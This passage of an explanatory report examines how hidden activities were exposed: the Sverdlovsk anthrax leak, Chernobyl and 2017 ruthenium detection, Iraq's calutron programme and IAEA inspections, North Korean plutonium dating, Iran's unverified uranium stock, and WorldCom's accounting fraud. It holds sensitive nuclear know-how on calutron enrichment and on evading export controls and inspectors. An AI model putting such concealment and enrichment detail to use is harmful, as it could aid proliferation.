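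The team next tried to work out when and where the victims had inhaled the spores. It knew where 66 patients lived and worked. Nine of them lived and worked outside the southern district where most of the others fell ill, but relatives recalled that five of the nine had attended army reserve classes there, at a base called Compound 32. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they had probably inhaled the spores during the daytime that week.

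The team then marked where each patient had probably been during the day, placing most workers at their workplaces and pensioners at home. Sixty of the 66 locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, with its northern end at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility next to the reservists' base.

Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so there would be no reason to expect the cases to form a line. Spores carried by the wind would produce a line, so the team checked the city airport's wind records. Between the start of the reservists' classes and the first illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction.

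All six villages with infected livestock also lay on the same line, up to 50 km from Compound 19. The first confirmed animal deaths were two sheep on 5 April. The livestock deaths had made the meat story believable, but the animals had probably inhaled spores from the same cloud.

A leak at Compound 19 need not have caused many more cases nearby than farther away, as one objection held, because a cloud widens as it thins. In the team's model, the dose along the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 km and 3 km downwind, but the cloud became about ten times as wide, so the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

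Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or how the spores escaped. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to workers who removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, and such a small release does not disprove their claim. Meselson's study proved that the anthrax came from the facility, but the evidence of a huge weapons programme came mainly from Biopreparat defectors.

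The Russian government never settled on an account of its own. President Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. The head of his disarmament committee then cast doubt on this.

### The alarm at Forsmark

Chernobyl was a known civilian power station, so the Soviet government had only the accident to hide. The reactor exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried radioactive material north-west. Some of Sweden's 25 permanent radiation stations recorded a rise on 27 April. Swedish authorities began collecting the stations' data systematically on 28 April, after an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant.

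Monitors at Forsmark's gate went off when employees who had crossed open ground passed through. According to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, staff found nothing unusual in the reactor buildings or chimneys, but managers sent about 800 people away as a precaution. The institute responsible for radiation protection in Sweden heard from Forsmark at around 10:00 that morning, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). A research centre 200 km down the coast then reported abnormal levels too, as did laboratories in Finland and Denmark, so a leak at Forsmark was an unlikely cause.

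At 12:15 the institute's staff contacted Sweden's defence research institute, which ran sensitive air samplers to check whether countries were obeying nuclear test bans. Its scientists immediately analysed a filter from Stockholm, and the proportions of isotopes showed that the material came from a reactor, not a bomb. Caesium-134 helps to distinguish the two because it builds up in a reactor as fuel absorbs neutrons over months, while a bomb explodes too quickly to make much of it.

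The scientists also had a daily calculation of where the air over Stockholm had come from. It pointed to the western Soviet Union, where five nuclear sites were possible sources. They reported all this at about 13:00, some 45 minutes after learning of the problem.

They still did not know which plant was responsible. They first suspected Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer than Chernobyl, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. That evening the Soviet Union acknowledged that a reactor at Chernobyl had failed. The timing suggests that the foreign measurements forced the admission, though the Soviet Union would have found it hard to stay silent anyway. A second contaminated cloud reached Sweden in early May.

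### Ruthenium from the Urals

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air, and within days 27 other European countries had detected it. The amounts were too small to endanger the public, but they were the highest in Europe for that isotope since Chernobyl. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) explains how scientists narrowed down the source. A damaged reactor would have released many other isotopes too, and the quantity of ruthenium was far too large to have come from a medical device, which left a plant that processed used reactor fuel.

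Some of the highest readings came from Romania, and Russian officials suggested that the release had happened there. But many Romanian stations took several readings a day, which showed the cloud crossing the country from east to west. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) used 1,100 air measurements and 200 fallout measurements to trace the release to the southern Urals, and possibly to Mayak, the plant where the tank had exploded 60 years earlier.

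The ruthenium also contained a clue to its age. Some stations found traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio between them therefore halves about every 44 days:

1 ÷ (1/39.2 − 1/371.8) ≈ 44 days

After 18 months the ratio has halved about 12 times, to roughly one six-thousandth of its original value, which sensitive instruments can still detect. After four years it has halved 33 times, to about a ten-billionth. The team concluded that the fuel had left its reactor only about 18 months to two years earlier, while most plants wait at least four years before processing spent fuel.

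Mayak had a reason to hurry because it had agreed to make a very intense source of cerium-144 for a physics experiment in Italy. Half of any cerium-144 decays in 285 days, so the plant needed fuel that had recently left a reactor. Mayak failed to produce the source, and the backers cancelled the experiment in February 2018.

Mayak also had a military history, so Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested whether the ruthenium came from weapons work. The mixture of stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, not plutonium production for weapons.

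Rosatom, the state company that oversees Mayak, said none of its sites had reported an incident. Leonid Bolshov, who chaired a Russian Academy of Sciences commission on the release, pointed to low contamination in the soil around the plant and argued that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. International officials had confirmed that no satellite with a suitable power source re-entered at the time. Low soil contamination is also weak evidence against a release from the plant, because a narrow cloud misses most of the nearby ground. A French group found significant ruthenium in only one of eight soil samples near Mayak, and that sample came from the cloud's probable path.

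The French commissioner, Jean-Luc Lachaume, said the commission's foreign members all agreed that the source was probably in the Mayak region. Its Russian members disagreed. The IAEA asked 43 countries about the release, and none reported an event that could explain it. The agency rates an accident's severity only after the country where it happened reports it, so Russia's denial also kept the accident off the official scale. By June 2020 no country had accepted responsibility.

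### What accidents can expose

| Accident | Evidence that reached outsiders | Time to public proof | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, 1936 | The ship itself | Britain kept its findings private | Britain did not ask for one |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Ecology papers about contaminated land | About 22 years | After nearly 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Victims' whereabouts, autopsies and wind records | 14 to 15 years | Yeltsin's remark after 13 years, later disputed |
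| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radioactive air in several countries | Less than 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | Radioactive air in 28 countries | About 2 months, for the region | None by June 2020 |

Proof came fastest when the evidence crossed a border and reached instruments that the responsible state did not control. The Sverdlovsk team got its wind records from an archive in Colorado, but these were of little use without the victims' addresses, which it could collect only with Russian cooperation. Even rapid proof did not guarantee an admission, as the ruthenium case shows.

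Outsiders can't rely on an accident to expose a secret plant. If a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that outsiders notice, the chance that it runs for 20 years without one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Careful operators can reduce that risk, so accidents are most likely to expose careless ones. Inspectors who can enter a site don't have to wait for an accident, because they can take samples from its surfaces.

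To expose a hidden programme, an accident also has to release something that travels beyond the site. If the filter at Compound 19 had been in place, the same work could have continued without leaving a trace in the city. Some kinds of concealment involve nothing that an accident could release. If a captain falsely records the catch as "bigeye" in the logbook, the boat can sink without revealing what was in the hold.

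## Why was Iraq's nuclear work missed before 1991 and imagined in 2003?

Inspectors can take samples only where they have access. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year, but it checked little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to make uranium for bombs. Eleven years later, the American and British governments concluded that Iraq was hiding active weapons programmes, when it had none.

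### What inspectors were looking for

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, these safeguards did not test whether a country's declaration was complete. Inspectors usually could not enter even the building next door to one they inspected, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

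The agency could ask for a special inspection of another site, but it had never done so in Iraq, and no government had given it a reason to. It assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants. But its directors had a policy of not working with those services, according to former inspectors Davis and Kay in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they started the secret work because Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. From 1982, Iraq explored several ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

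Iraq also misused a declared reactor at Tuwaitha. It put fuel into a bundle meant only for display, irradiated it and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. It got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from its checks. A bomb needs kilograms, but Iraq had shown that it could cheat at a site that inspectors visited regularly.

### An obsolete machine

Iraq's main method used calutrons, which separate uranium atoms by mass. A calutron gives the atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and bends the beam with a magnet. Heavier atoms follow a wider curve, whose radius grows with the square root of their mass:

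√(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.994

If uranium-238 follows a curve with a radius of 1 metre, as in several Iraqi designs, uranium-235 follows a curve with a radius about 6 mm smaller. After half a circle the two beams land about 13 mm apart, so a collector in the right place catches mostly uranium-235.

The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then stopped using them for weapons work because they were slow, expensive and needed enormous amounts of electricity. A typical machine might collect a few hundred milligrams of uranium-235 a day, according to *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991). About 90% of the uranium misses the collectors, and staff have to take the machine apart and scrub the uranium off with acid.

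These drawbacks mattered less to Iraq, which had spare hydroelectric power and did not need cheap uranium. Modern computer controls also made the machines more reliable. A Los Alamos report had warned in 1982 that calutrons might appeal to a country with plenty of cash, electricity and workers. Its list of 20 countries that had researched calutrons did not include Iraq.

The United States had declassified much of the calutron technology and did not specifically control exports of the parts. In 1989 American customs officers seized 27 large vacuum pumps because they doubted the stated use, but in 1990 they let through four high-voltage power supplies without review. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories finished them.

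But better controls on calutron parts might not have stopped the programme. Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Suppliers needed permission to export the special steel and carbon-fibre rotors for these machines, but Iraq still obtained plenty of both.

Iraq built its first large calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no air defences or multiple fences, because the surrounding area was closed to the public. An underground cable supplied its electricity. Western analysts noticed the plant during the war but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles.

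Only 8 of the 70 planned separators in Tarmiya's main building were running when the bombing began. Iraq said the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4%. With all 70 working as designed, the plant could have made enough for one or two bombs a year, but Davis and Kay were not sure that Iraq would have managed this. Iraq had aimed to have a weapon in 1991, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks a bomb made from Iraq's own uranium was unlikely before late 1992.

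### How the programme came to light

The first hint may have come from people whom Iraq had held hostage near nuclear sites. An official told Albright and Hibbs that particles removed from some of the Western hostages, after Iraq released them in December 1990, suggested that calutrons were operating. Calutrons leave a distinctive trace, uranium with extremely little uranium-235. American officials would not say whether the particles contained such uranium, and they did not consider the evidence conclusive.

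The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons material and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq first denied having any. On 27 April it listed the material the IAEA already knew about and some other facilities, but left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and the weapons laboratories, according to FAS.

The first inspection team arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha and scattered rubble to hide the evidence. Iraq said the plant at Tarmiya made electrical transformers. The inspectors doubted this because the plant had a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets.

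During this visit an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country. He had come home in May 1990 to fetch his family, and the government had forced him to join the secret programme. He told American officials about the calutrons and identified many of the sites. Veterans of the wartime American programme then looked again at the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and saw what the buildings were for.

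The engineer was much less reliable on quantities. One official compared him to a car worker who installs a single component but claims to know the car's top speed. According to press reports, he claimed that Iraq had made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium. An intelligence estimate leaked to newspapers put the figure at 12 kg, based on assumptions that had no supporting evidence. The inspectors estimated 3 kg at most.

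Satellite pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs soon after the first team left. On 23 June guards refused to let a second team into the military camp that held the discs, and when the team got in three days later the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors went unannounced to another camp, at Fallujah. The guards turned them away, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Others drove around the camp, caught up with nearly 100 trucks and photographed calutron magnets on them while Iraqi security men fired shots.

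The photographs provided public evidence for the engineer's account. On 7 July, about nine years after its calutron research began, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but said the work was peaceful. Dust samples from buildings and equipment helped disprove Iraq's remaining cover stories.

Inspectors needed documents to show that the uranium was for bombs. Iraq had kept moving its records to hide them from inspectors, but intelligence led a team to two buildings in central Baghdad on 23 and 24 September. One stood across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months. The team found payrolls, purchasing records and calculations for an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the nuclear material. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days, but the team got about 70,000 pages to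 Vienna. Iraq admitted in October that it had done weapons research.

Even these papers left out a crash programme, begun in 1990, to build a bomb with uranium from research reactor fuel that was already under IAEA safeguards. It came to light when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Inspectors visited six months apart, so even if they counted every fuel element correctly, Iraq could have turned the fuel into a weapon before they returned.

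Iraq responded to Kamel's defection by giving the UN more than half a million pages of documents, which it said he had hidden on his chicken farm. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but that part of his evidence received much less attention.

### Looking for what a state leaves out

The IAEA's reforms became known as Programme 93+2 because they began in 1993 and were meant to take two years. One of the main changes was environmental sampling, which inspectors had used in Iraq. The agency's board approved it for routine use from 1996, starting with enrichment plants and "hot cells", the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue explain that the IAEA first takes samples to establish a plant's normal signature, so that later samples can reveal a change.

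Laboratories test single particles because the average for a whole sample can hide a highly enriched one. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium, with 0.7% uranium-235, and one equally heavy particle at 90%. The average is about 0.8%, which might not look alarming, but testing the particles one by one would reveal the bomb-grade uranium.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that even the best filters let traces escape, so sampling would be very good at exposing secret work at declared sites. Sampling would therefore probably have caught the experiments at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because inspectors had no reason to go there and sampling the air across a whole country would be very expensive.

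Another change required states to declare new plants earlier. Under the old rule, a state normally had to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally spend years building an enrichment plant in secret. The revised rule requires the design as soon as the state decides to build.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires states that accept it to report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, even if they involve no material under safeguards. It also lets inspectors visit other buildings on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and ask to see places elsewhere to resolve a question. These powers are much weaker than those the UN had in defeated Iraq, and each state chooses whether to accept them. AI agreements modeled on safeguards, as some researchers propose,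 would also depend on states' consent.

### What the isotopes showed in North Korea

Inspectors tried the new approach in North Korea in 1992, before most of these reforms. The country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories.

Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that slowly turns into americium-241. Half of it decays in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero:

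| Time since separation | Americium-241 atoms per 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 |
| 2 years | 10 |
| 3 years | 16 |

The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had done so only once, every sample should have given the same date. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA concluded from the samples and other information that North Korea's first report did not match the work it had done.

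The IAEA had needed a defector and a truck chase to find out about Iraq's undeclared programme, but it detected a false North Korean statement about a declared plant from samples collected with a few cloths. The samples could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

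### Why Iraq looked guilty in 2002

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. By then the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make a useful amount of bomb material. But Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) reports that experts were still worried about unresolved questions, including two bomb designs that one watchdog group said Iraq had never surrendered.

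In October 2002 a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick, and because Iraq already used tubes of the same size in artillery rockets. Both sides had the same measurements and disagreed about purpose, as in the English diesel ruling of 2026.

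Other claims depended on forged or invented evidence. Letters about a uranium sale from Niger were forgeries, and one bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American analysts relied on his account without questioning him themselves. In 2011 he admitted he had made it up.

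Inspectors returned in November 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He said the Niger documents were not authentic and the tubes were probably for rockets. Hans Blix, whose team looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported that it had found no stockpiles but that Iraq had left many questions unanswered. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

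Why did these reports change so few minds in Washington and London? Part of the answer is that officials expected Iraq to be good at hiding things. Say an analyst believes there is an 80% chance that a country has a secret programme, and inspectors then search for months and find nothing. If they would have found a real programme 60% of the time, the chance falls to about 62%:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.62

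If the analyst thinks that inspectors would have found a program only 10% of the time, the chance stays at 78%. Iraq's deceptions in 1991 had given analysts a good reason to choose the lower rate, and Kamel's revelations in 1995 had strengthened that reason. But with a rate that low, Iraq could have passed almost any amount of inspection without being cleared.

### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

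In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons. Because no inspectors were present and Iraq did not keep proper records, it later lacked the evidence it needed to show that it had destroyed them.

In January 2003, Blix gave the example of Iraq's chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix called this material unaccounted for, and in February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The gap would have been the same whether Iraq had hidden the bombs, destroyed them or miscounted them.

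After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, had also led the team in the Baghdad car park. In January 2004 he told a Senate committee that almost everyone, including him, had been wrong. That autumn the group, now led by Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Also in 1991, Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile, apart from some old munitions that were found later. The group also concluded that the aluminium tubes were for rockets.

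Duelfer found that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and that he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. An Iraqi scientist had kept centrifuge parts and documents buried in his garden since the early 1990s. So Iraq was still concealing something in 2002, but only the remains of a programme that had ended.

American inquiries in 2004 and 2005 blamed weak sources and poor analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. A later Senate committee report, led by Democrats and opposed by most of the committee's Republicans, accused the Bush administration of presenting uncertain intelligence as fact. Both criticisms could be right, because politicians can make a weak estimate more misleading by leaving out its caveats.

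### An empty tunnel

False alarms had happened before. Thorne reports that in February 1992 the tenth IAEA team in Iraq searched for an alleged underground reactor and found no evidence of one. That alarm was easy to resolve because inspectors could go and look.

A similar suspicion about North Korea took much longer to settle. In 1994 the country agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. By 1998 American intelligence suspected that a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west, was for a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, the United States promised to help it grow potatoes, and a US team entered the site in May 1999.

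It found an unfinished and mostly empty network of tunnels. The State Department said the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a separation plant, though North Korea could have adapted them with major changes. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new.

The visits settled the question about one site but could not rule out nuclear work elsewhere. In the same period North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Disproving a suspicion about one site can therefore leave people wrongly reassured about the rest of the country.

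### What inspectors cannot see in Iran

War can also create gaps in an inventory. After Iraqi troops abandoned Tuwaitha in 2003, looters emptied uranium barrels and used them to store drinking water. The IAEA accounted for tons of uranium that people had feared lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Experts Locate Uranium*. It has been unable to make a similar check in Iran since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025.

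The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. These figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026):

| Enriched uranium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gas form, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 kg |
| Gas form, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Gas form, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Gas form, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
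| Other forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

The 440.9 kg of 60% material is the most worrying, because it needs little further enrichment for use in a bomb. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, so this is enough for about ten bombs. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the material and estimated the other 8 kg, partly from the plants' operating records.

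Inspectors should normally check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and the IAEA could not give its size, composition or location. Satellite images show regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA cannot tell from the images whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

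Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Iran later said the plant had been attacked too. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

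Inspectors had lost some of this knowledge before the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. A small undeclared plant could use uranium already enriched to 60%, and the IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that no such plant exists.

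In June 2026, after the two sides signed an outline agreement to end the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station that month and again in September, but by mid-November Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed sites.

Iran says it cannot discuss wider monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It also worries that information given to the IAEA could leak, and it has promised to resume full cooperation when conditions allow. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's fear of attack is reasonable after two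 bombing campaigns, but it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding uranium. Its refusal to report what survived fits either explanation.

The IAEA cannot complete a balance check without measuring the closing stock. Even if inspectors return, some containers may be buried or broken, and some uranium may have leaked into the rubble. If inspectors find only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, Iran may be unable to prove that the bombs destroyed the rest, just as Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed in 1991.

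## How did WorldCom hide costs by relabelling them?

In 2001 and early 2002, accountants at WorldCom, an American telephone company, moved about $3.5 billion of ordinary running costs into accounts meant for long-lasting equipment. The full amount stayed on the company's books, but the new label kept most of it from reducing profit in the year it was spent.

### Expenses and assets

An expense is the cost of something a company uses up straight away, such as a month's electricity, and it reduces that period's profit by the full amount. An asset, such as a cable, lasts for years, so accountants spread its cost over its useful life. "Capitalising" a cost means recording it as an asset.

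Suppose a company pays $100 million for a service that it should treat as an expense, but capitalises it over ten years instead:

| | Recorded as an expense | Recorded as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid in year 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Charged against profit in year 1 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Charged in each of years 2 to 10 | Nothing | $10 million |
| Total charged | $100 million | $100 million |

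The relabelling raises first-year profit by $90 million and lowers profit by $10 million in each of the next nine years. A company that does this once will find it hard to stop. To raise the second year's profit by $90 million as well, it has to relabel about $111 million, because it must also deduct $10 million of the costs it relabelled the year before.

Time's *Cynthia Cooper* compares WorldCom to someone who pays their phone bills but records the payments as the cost of building a phone tower in the backyard.

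### The ratio WorldCom wanted to protect

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls and data over the parts of a route that it didn't own. These fees, called line costs, made up about half its expenses, and investors watched them as a share of revenue. From 1999 to early 2002, WorldCom tried to keep the reported share at about 42%, although the true figure was typically above 50%.

The fullest account is *Report of Investigation*, by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003). All three joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke. They could not interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, finance chief Scott Sullivan or controller David Myers.

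Ebbers had built the company by buying others with WorldCom shares, so he needed the share price to keep rising. In 2000 his planned merger with Sprint, another phone company, ended because competition regulators objected. WorldCom had also signed long leases for network capacity that its customers turned out not to need, and it would have to pay heavy penalties to leave them early.

Sullivan's team first used reserves to lower reported line costs. When a company has used a service but not yet received the bill, it estimates the cost, counts it as an expense and records a reserve to pay it. If it reserves $100 million and the bills come to $92 million, it can properly release the other $8 million, which reduces that quarter's reported costs.

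WorldCom released reserves without checking whether it still needed them, saved some surpluses for bad quarters, and used money reserved for taxes and bad debts to reduce its reported line costs. The only recorded support for one $239 million release was a Post-it note with the amount on it. Such entries reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000.

By the end of 2000 the large reserves were nearly gone. The merger with Sprint would have replenished them, according to the bankruptcy examiner's findings, reported in The Register (2002). In its case against Myers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that senior managers thought releasing more reserves would be too likely to expose them, and then turned to capitalising line costs.

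### "Prepaid capacity"

A manager had suggested in July 2000 that WorldCom could treat its unused network capacity as an asset. Myers and the head of general accounting looked into the idea and found nothing in the accounting rules to support it.

On 17 April 2001, managers responsible for line costs reported that they could not reach the target. The ratio for the first quarter was heading for about 50%. Nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%. Accountants had cut reported line costs by $771 million, mostly by moving $544 million to an asset account and describing it as "prepaid capacity". They made similar entries in each of the next four quarters:

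| Quarter | Line costs moved to asset accounts | Other improper reductions |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2001 | $544 million | $227 million |
| April–June 2001 | $560 million | $50 million |
| July–September 2001 | $743 million | None |
| October–December 2001 | $841 million | $100 million |
| January–March 2002 | $818 million | None |
| Total | $3,506 million | $377 million |

Accountants relabelled the second quarter's $50 million differently, moving it from line costs to general overheads. Overheads are also an expense, so profit stayed the same and only the ratio improved.

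WorldCom still charged $14.7 billion of line costs against profit in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*. If that was 42% of revenue, revenue was about $35 billion. Adding back the $3.055 billion that WorldCom first admitted moving that year would raise line costs to about 51% of revenue. Relabelling roughly a sixth of line costs turned a loss of $662 million into a profit of $2.4 billion, according to Time.

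The rules required WorldCom to count these costs immediately. Sullivan later defended the entries by arguing that WorldCom had leased the capacity to earn future revenue, so it should wait for that revenue before counting the cost. Some directors who were not accountants found this reasonable, but the amounts didn't fit his explanation. In April 2001 managers had identified about $971 million of costs that WorldCom might defer that year, mostly from unused capacity, but accountants capitalised nearly $2.7 billion and put some of it in furniture accounts. Beresford and colleagues found that the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42%.

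Staff and managers also took steps to hide the entries. In August 2001 the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, planned to examine the account used for unfinished construction projects, which contained the first $544 million of relabelled costs. Six days after receiving the plan, the head of property accounting moved that amount out and split it among ten fibre-optic cable assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Staff labelled them "SS Capacity", after Scott Sullivan. The following month managers had the 2001 budget for line costs cut retroactively by $2.7 billion, so directors wouldn't ask why costs were so far below budget.

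### How Cynthia Cooper's team found the entries

Cynthia Cooper led WorldCom's internal audit department, which checked the company's operations. She reported in most respects to Sullivan, and until 2002 her department generally left auditing the financial statements to Andersen.

Her team nearly found the entries in late 2001, during a review of capital spending. A chart they received listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate" for the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.9 billion for the division that ran WorldCom's entire network. An auditor asked what kinds of projects the $2.3 billion covered. Soon afterwards somebody revised the chart, and the final audit report gave the figure as only $174 million, with a footnote that it excluded "line costs" among other items. Line costs did not belong in capital spending at all, but the auditors were focusing on how staff spent money in the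 field and did not pursue the footnote.

In May 2002 Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit, and accounts of her reasons differ. The head of property accounting had sent her department an article about a former employee's concerns over how WorldCom accounted for labour costs. Some staff thought this tip was the reason, but Cooper said its specific allegations were not. The SEC had also sent WorldCom an inquiry in March, and Sullivan had recently screamed at Cooper over her audit of bad debts in the wireless business.

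Her team was trying to explain a $3 billion difference between cash spending and the amounts in the accounts. On 29 May the director of financial planning told them that part of a gap between spending reports came from "prepaid capacity", a term they apparently hadn't heard before. He put prepaid capacity at about $800 million a quarter and said he didn't understand it, though he had been adjusting reports to include it for a year.

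Myers suggested that the auditors spend their time elsewhere. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter, because managers wanted to "clean up" some items first. Sullivan had been planning to write off the false assets in a large restructuring charge, so a delay of a few months might have let him hide them among genuine losses.

Cooper refused to wait. In July 2001 Myers had told the employee in charge of security for the accounting system to keep Cooper's department out of the area containing head-office adjustments. But in 2002 Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, gained access to the journal entries and quickly found the transfers, which were very large and in round numbers. An operations manager with access had independently found them in about ten minutes in May 2002.

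On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked an accountant who had made one of the entries what it was for. She said she didn't know and referred them to her boss, who said the same and referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and said he would not create any. WorldCom's new outside auditor, KPMG, rejected Sullivan's defence, and the board fired him.

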